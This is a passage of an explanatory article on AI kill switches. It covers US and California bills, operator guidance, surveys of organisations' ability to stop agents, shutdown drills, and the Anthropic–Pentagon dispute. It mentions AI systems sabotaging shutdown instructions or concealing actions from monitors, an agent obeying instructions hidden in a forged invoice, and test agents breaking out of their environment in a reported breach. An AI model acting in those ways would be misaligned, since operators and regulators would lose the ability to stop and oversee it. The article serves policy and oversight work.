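| Shut down the system | No copy gets another reply | Every user, until the provider restarts it |

The bill doesn't require these capabilities to work without the model's cooperation. They probably would, because all four act on the provider's servers and accounts. None of them reaches the company's harnesses or a fallback model from another provider.

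The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as establishing a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, but the bill's text would only require the department to consider mandating graduated measures, such as throttling a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. The department's voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would be due 90 days after the binding rules, so companies might have to build the switch before they had the guidance.

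The department could order a company to act after a *covered incident*. These incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment of the system's actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, also counts, with no minimum harm. If a copy of the invoice agent followed instructions hidden in a forged bill, that would arguably meet the definition, and the model provider would have to report it within 15 days of learning of it. If this happened in one session in 10,000, a provider that handled ten million sessions a day and detected every case would have to file a thousand reports a day.

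Yet the bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in that its sponsors cite as a reason for it. The definition excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The department could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But OpenAI wasn't offering the model to anyone, so the bill might still not apply.

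The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could and confirm that it had complied. It would have to do this "as soon as practicable", and the bill sets no separate deadline for the shutdown, which could take seconds or, as OpenAI's did in July, several days.

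The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the company's own data. Any of these would be better evidence than the company's word, but the bill doesn't require a company to demonstrate its switch before an emergency. Nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so their customers might never see it.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

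The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so shutting it down for a week would cost about $10 million, far less than the $140 million the company could be fined for refusing. But a company that earned $50 billion a year from its system would lose almost $1 billion in a week, so paying the fine might be cheaper than obeying. The government could also sue, which may be the stronger threat to the largest companies.

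Most companies that deploy agents would have no duties under the bill. The invoice company, for example, doesn't sell access to its agent or earn $500 million from it. It might not learn of an emergency order until its model stopped replying.

### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Tom Kean Jr., also a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

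The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 15 September, is closer to the invoice company's needs because it concerns agents. ITPro reports that the bill would have NIST, the US standards institute, develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling agents. These could help a buyer compare products, but private companies generally don't have to follow NIST's standards unless a contract or another law requires it.

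### California's second attempt

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of certain large models to build in the ability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. The duty covered only models the developer directly controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, concerned that it would stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous.

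A year later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that created a way to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and set a civil penalty for noncompliance (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The law doesn't require a kill switch.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. One proposal for them to consider was a kill switch for the most advanced models that an independent organisation would regularly verify, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not itself require companies to install a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out.

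The resulting recommendations would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Requiring a demonstration would improve on H.R. 9917, since a company could discover that its switch didn't work before it needed it. The demonstration's value would depend on who checked it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they assess. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which should reduce that pressure.

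The state could also order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. They could therefore act before harm occurred, whereas Homeland Security would have to wait for a covered incident. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. According to CalMatters, the power is for cases in which a company refuses to act.

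All this needs legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Congress might interfere through the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, which in its original form would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary on 19 November of a version that would keep stricter state laws, but had not yet published the text.

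### Advice for operators

The most useful text for the invoice company is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which is not legally binding. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it as joint guidance in May 2026. It recommends that people be able to monitor an agent live and interrupt it during a task, and that software automatically restrict the agent's permissions if it behaves unexpectedly. It also advises using short-lived credentials and testing the incident response plan.

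The agencies advise requiring human approval where a mistake would be serious, and one of their examples is outbound network traffic. Nobody could approve every call from forty copies that together make 20 calls a second. The company could instead require approval only for new destinations and unusually large transfers.

The guidance also recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. If this relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, it can't replace an external switch. The guidance sets no time limit for interrupting an agent. Britain's NCSC, one of the six agencies, went a little further in August and advised being able to "pull the plug" immediately.

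The agencies would probably object to the invoice agent itself, because they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, an attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to financial systems and email to approve payments without setting off an alarm.

ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security products, so it benefits from concern about this, but the result is consistent with the absence of any general duty to have a kill switch.

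### Objections and replies

The Indian Express (2026) reports that a majority of experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. One reason is that AI has no single off switch. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro that somebody would have to find an AI system on every phone, laptop and network before shutting it down. This objection is weaker against H.R. 9917, which requires a company to stop only its own system. A company that sells access to a model already has to control who can use its servers.

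A shutdown mechanism also gives hackers something to attack. Denying the government access to the company's servers removes one way in, but hackers could still attack the company's own controls.

Paul objected in the Senate over disruption, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says small companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, so one shutdown could affect many of them.

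Like CrowdStrike's chief executive, supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that a reliable stop would speed up adoption. In the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, head of The AI Policy Network, predicts that developers able to shut down their agents will release products sooner and win more customers. The graduated measures are a better answer to the worry about disruption, but they would need to be a firm requirement.

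In a stronger argument, Lieu's office says the Department of Commerce had already used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. If the government can shut down a model without the bill, rejecting the bill would leave customers exposed to sudden shutdowns without the notice and the limits on government power that it would provide.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. Critics feared that SB 1047 would "squash the open-source AI community", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban releasing a model's weights, because no developer could comply after releasing them. H.R. 9917 would have the department consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions, but doesn't specify the outcome.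 Lieu and Moran's announcement doesn't discuss the problem. If the rules covered only the developer's own servers, only the operator of each downloaded copy could stop it, and most of those operators would have no duty to prepare to do so.

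## What does a kill switch show about who controls a deployment?

A company can have some control over an agent it can't stop, because it can limit in advance what the agent is able to do. So one short argument for kill switches, that if you can't stop an agent you don't control it, is too strong if taken literally. Suppose the invoice company had a second agent that could only read suppliers' public price lists and fill in one spreadsheet. If its stop button broke, the company would still have decided in advance everything that agent could do.

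The argument works better for an agent that chooses actions nobody specified. The invoice agent, for example, picks its payees from the bills it reads. The company can set limits beforehand, but they cover only the problems somebody foresaw. To deal with any other problem, the company has to intervene after seeing what the agent is doing, so it needs at least the ability to stop the agent to have control over it. It also has to be able to do so quickly enough, since it can't control harm that takes a minute if stopping the agent takes an hour.

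But someone can stop an agent without controlling it. The office landlord can stop some of the copies by cutting the power, and the bank can stop the payments by freezing the account, yet neither decides which bills the agent pays. Even the company could have a switch that always works and still not know what its agent had been doing.

### What a company needs before it can stop an agent

To stop an agent at the network edge, a company has to know where the agent runs, tell its traffic and credentials apart from everyone else's, own a point on its path to outside systems, and have the authority to act. The stop may fail if any one of these is missing.

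Companies can easily lose track of an agent when a trial ends. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. Many of these agents had credentials and access to company systems that nobody removed. If the invoice company tried out a purchasing agent in the spring and forgot about it, the agent wouldn't be on anyone's list when the stop order went out. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should record which processes depend on AI models, which providers serve those models, and what data and systems they connect to.

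An agent's actions are hard to identify when it uses somebody else's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed organisations about this for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), commissioned by Aembit, which manages identities for software. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% of the organisations used shared or generic accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 12% weren't sure what their agents used. Many used several methods at once. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* adds that 68% couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. If the invoice agent logs in as the bookkeeper, revoking its access locks out the bookkeeper too, and the bank's records won't show which of them paid the forger.

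The company can intercept the invoice agent's traffic at its three network edges, but not the traffic of an agent that a vendor runs.

Who controls a deployment depends partly on how the organisation divides authority. Help Net Security reports that security, development, engineering and IT teams share responsibility for how agents gain access, with no single team in charge. At 2 p.m., all four teams might be able to revoke the invoice agent's tokens, but each might wait for another to do it.

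### Who can cut off what

The company's position depends largely on how the agent was deployed. In the table, "the company" is the organisation that uses the agent or, in the last row, the one the agent attacks. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

| Deployment | Model inference | Running process | Credentials | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own agent and own model | The company | The company | The company | The company |
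| Its own agent with a hosted model, like the invoice agent | The model provider, or the company by disabling its key | The company | The company | The company |
| An agent inside a vendor's software service | The vendor or its model provider | The vendor | The company, for access to its own systems; the vendor, for the rest | The vendor; the company can block only traffic to its own systems |
| An agent on an employee's laptop | The model provider or the account holder; for a local model, whoever controls the laptop | The employee, or the company if it manages the laptop | The company, for its own systems; the employee, for personal accounts | The company, while the laptop uses its network; otherwise the employee |
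| An open-weight model run by a stranger | The stranger, or the firm that rents them the machines | The stranger, or the firm that rents them the machines | Whoever issued the credentials the agent uses | The stranger or their internet provider; the company can block only traffic to its own systems |

The first row describes the strongest position, but only if the company owns the machines. If it rents them, its cloud provider can make most of these cuts too. The entries in the credentials column hold only if each service checks for revoked tokens right away, which many don't.

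When an agent runs inside a vendor's software, the company's best option is usually to revoke the access it gave the vendor. Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* warns that such agents inherit standing access from the employee who created them. If the finance director set up the agent, revoking the agent's access may also revoke the director's. The company can avoid this by giving the agent a separate account from the start.

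Agents on laptops are harder to find. Okta says that coding tools on employees' machines are invisible to cloud-based security controls and store credentials in plain text. It cites a report that calls them "the largest blind spot" in most companies' agent security. Okta has a commercial interest here because it sells identity management, but the network problem exists regardless, because when an employee takes the laptop home, the agent's traffic leaves through the employee's own router.

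If the agent belongs to a stranger, the company can only protect its own systems. It can refuse the traffic, revoke any stolen credentials and complain to the firm that hosts the machine, but none of this stops the agent from attacking somebody else.

### A drill that shows the real position

A company can fill in this table from its contracts and network diagrams, but only a drill will show whether the answers are right. The drill with the one-cent forged bill measures how long staff take to notice a problem and stop it. A second kind of drill measures how many agents the staff can reach.

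The test agent should be harmless. It could send one numbered message a second to a server that the company owns outside its network. Somebody outside the operations team starts twelve copies in the kinds of places where real agents run, and keeps the list. Then the staff on duty do the following:

1. They order a stop for the test agent, and the outside server records when the last byte from each copy arrives.
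2. They restart all the copies, disconnect the control service and measure again.
3. They try to relaunch a stopped copy without clearing the stop.
4. They compare the results with the list and count the copies they missed.

They should also write down every outsider they had to call. The invoice company might get these results:

| Where the copies ran | Last byte after the stop order | Last byte after disconnecting the control service | Relaunch without clearance |
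|---|---|---|---|
| Office (4 copies) | 2 s | 27 s | Fails |
| First cloud region (3) | 2 s | 29 s | Fails |
| Second cloud region (3) | 2 s | Still sending after 10 min | Works while the service is disconnected |
| A vendor's platform (1) | 25 min, after a call to the vendor | Still sending after 10 min | Works |
| A laptop on home Wi-Fi (1) | Still sending the next day | Still sending the next day | Works |

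In the first test, the two cloud regions look equally good. The second test shows that nobody set up leases in the second region, so its three copies keep running with their last permission. The company controls those copies only while its own control service works. It controls the vendor's copy only when someone at the vendor answers the phone, and it doesn't control the laptop copy at all.

Staff missed two of the twelve planted copies in the first test, counting a copy as missed if it was still sending after ten minutes. They may therefore miss about a sixth of the company's real agents. With only twelve copies, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 48%, even if the copies are typical of real agents. Forgotten agents are probably harder to find than recently planted copies.

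A company that passes the drill should be careful about what it concludes. Suppose a switch fails with probability p each time, independently of earlier trials. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still has at least a 5% chance of producing such a clean record satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

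After ten clean drills, the failure rate could still be as high as about 30%, or 26% by the exact formula. Even the harness program that stopped all 120 of Munirathinam's test runs could fail up to 2.5% of the time on runs like those. To lower that limit to 1%, a company needs 300 clean trials, which would take 25 years at one a month. Automated nightly tests would take ten months, but a software update halfway through could make the earlier results irrelevant.

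The trials also have to be independent. Forty copies behind three edges don't count as forty trials, because a faulty edge fails for all its copies at once. Drills are therefore much better at exposing a missing lease or a forgotten laptop than at proving that a switch almost never fails.

### How many organisations can stop their agents

Surveys suggest that many organisations would do badly in such a drill, though their estimates of how many differ. Companies that sell remedies funded all the surveys described here, which rely on respondents' own accounts of what they can do.

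Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports the lowest figures. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, and the research firm Opinion Matters did the survey's fieldwork. Of the 900 senior technology leaders surveyed in October, only 17% gave each agent its own identity, and 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour.

Yet 58% of Gravitee's respondents had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. Even if that 58% included every organisation that can revoke access within an hour, about nine in ten of the group would still need longer.

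Gravitee's announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions, so it is unclear whether revoking access means shutting the agent out of one system or every system it can reach. The second is much harder, which could explain the low figure. The technology news site DIGIT reports that an earlier Gravitee study found that 22% of organisations treated agents as "independent, identity-bearing entities". The wording differs, so the fall from 22% to 17% isn't evidence of a decline. One executive in the earlier study admitted that their firm had discovered by accident that its agents were sharing passwords.

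Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) give higher figures, as does Cequence Security.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK | They can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% |
| Okta | Heads of security | They can revoke an agent's access within minutes | 26% |
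| Cequence Security | IT and security leaders at large organisations | They can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means | 32% |
| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, half of them in the EU and UK | They have a formal, documented way to terminate agents on demand | 30% |

Okta's figure of 26% for revoking access within minutes and Gravitee's 6% for doing so within an hour can't both be right about the same population, because an organisation that can do it within minutes can also do it within an hour. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since in a sample of 900 it would move Gravitee's figure by only about 1.5 percentage points. The difference more likely comes from who answered and what each company asked. In both the Okta and the Cequence surveys, another 55% of respondents said they would need hours.

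The higher figures may be too optimistic. In Cequence's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum. People who overestimate how tightly they have limited an agent may well overestimate how fast they could contain it.

The Kiteworks report gives two figures for kill switches. Its summary says 30% of organisations had formally deployed one. A later page says 21%, and describes the other 79% as having no automated way to terminate a misbehaving agent. The two may measure different things, because a note defines the 30% as a documented ability to terminate agents and distinguishes this from automated termination of sessions. But Kiteworks calls both a kill switch and compares both with the same forecast. ITPro gave the 79% a third meaning, organisations without a tested capability. Kiteworks discloses that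 it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and that this can cause errors.

Both figures also cover all 459 respondents, and only 64% of their organisations had AI in production. At most 47% of the organisations running AI therefore had a kill switch by the first figure, and at most 33% by the second. These limits assume that every organisation with a switch was running AI. Kiteworks also reports that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could terminate an agent. That seems low if more than half of them had no formal switch to test. Some may have counted informal tests, or the question may have had a separate answer for organisations without a switch.

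The exact shares are therefore unreliable. The surveys agree that most organisations can't stop an agent in the minutes when stopping it would matter, though the people behind the surveys sell the remedy and are unlikely to have understated the problem.

### When a government orders the stop

The table of deployments also shows that a model provider can stop an agent against its operator's wishes. It can stop every customer's agents at once, and in June 2026 the US government made one provider do so.

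The Department of Commerce placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic said the department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The controls required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing the models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

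The government didn't need its own switch because Anthropic already had one and had to obey the law. H.R. 9917 would rely on the same arrangement.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) says that users in allied countries lost access without warning until the US lifted the controls on 1 July, though Roll Call dates the end of the controls to late June. If the invoice company had been British and rented Fable 5, it could have stopped its agent at any moment in June but had no way to keep it running. A kill switch gives an operator only the power to stop an agent, and a business that depends on the agent also needs some power to keep it running.

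The university was announcing a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski on what this dependence means for Britain. They think Britain has almost no chance of competing head-to-head with American and Chinese developers. Instead, they recommend running frontier models locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch". They also want the government to include the risk in national risk registers and procurement terms, and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The paper is a preprint, so other researchers haven't yet reviewed it.

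The advice about guarantees is sound, because no contract with Anthropic could have overridden the June order. A promise from Washington would at least come from the government that issued the order. Running models locally is harder to judge. The operator, rather than the provider, would be able to cut off inference, but an American developer would first have to hand over the weights, and the US could restrict that or block later versions. Local models also remove a safeguard, because the provider couldn't help stop a British hospital's agent in an emergency, though it also couldn't interrupt the agent by mistake.

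Open-weight models could serve as a fallback, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the US has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' access to Chinese ones. If it asked its allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback would both depend on the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the possibility of the US denying the GPS signal was enough to prompt Europe to pay for Galileo and China to build BeiDou. The comparison suggests that the US also has something to lose by using this power, because customers who fear a shutdown will pay for alternatives.

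### Could Anthropic switch off the US military's models?

Anthropic can refuse service to any customer on its own servers. In a statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, it says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Whether it could also cut off the American military became an issue in a court case.

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in connection with military operations in 2024. In early 2026, the two sides disagreed over the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, according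 to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lawfare explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts, one in California and one in Washington, because the Pentagon invoked two statutes.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington court it had no visibility into its technology, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. In March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, had said that Anthropic's staff couldn't log in to the military's systems and that any update needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). Anthropic had an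 interest in saying this, but the Pentagon and its cloud provider were well placed to contradict it if it was false.

In April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. He said "operational control" belonged to the president as commander-in-chief and to the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

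The judges also disagreed with one another. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two statutes. She found that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September, the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law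 doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Much of what the two sides said about control could be true at once. Anthropic was describing what it could do to a model already running on the military's systems, while Katsas was describing what the company could do to a model's design, before delivery or in a later version. A supplier with no kill switch can still decide what its model will refuse to do, so the lack of a switch doesn't resolve the court's concern. But that concern isn't evidence that Anthropic could turn off a deployed copy.

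The Pentagon could stop using Claude, and it began removing the models from its workflows earlier in the year. But it couldn't make Claude perform tasks that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. The dispute arose because the Pentagon wanted that control, and the power to stop the model didn't provide it.

If Ramasamy's account is right, the Pentagon could also reject an update and keep the version it had tested, which few customers can do. The invoice company can stay on one version of its hosted model only as long as the provider keeps serving it.
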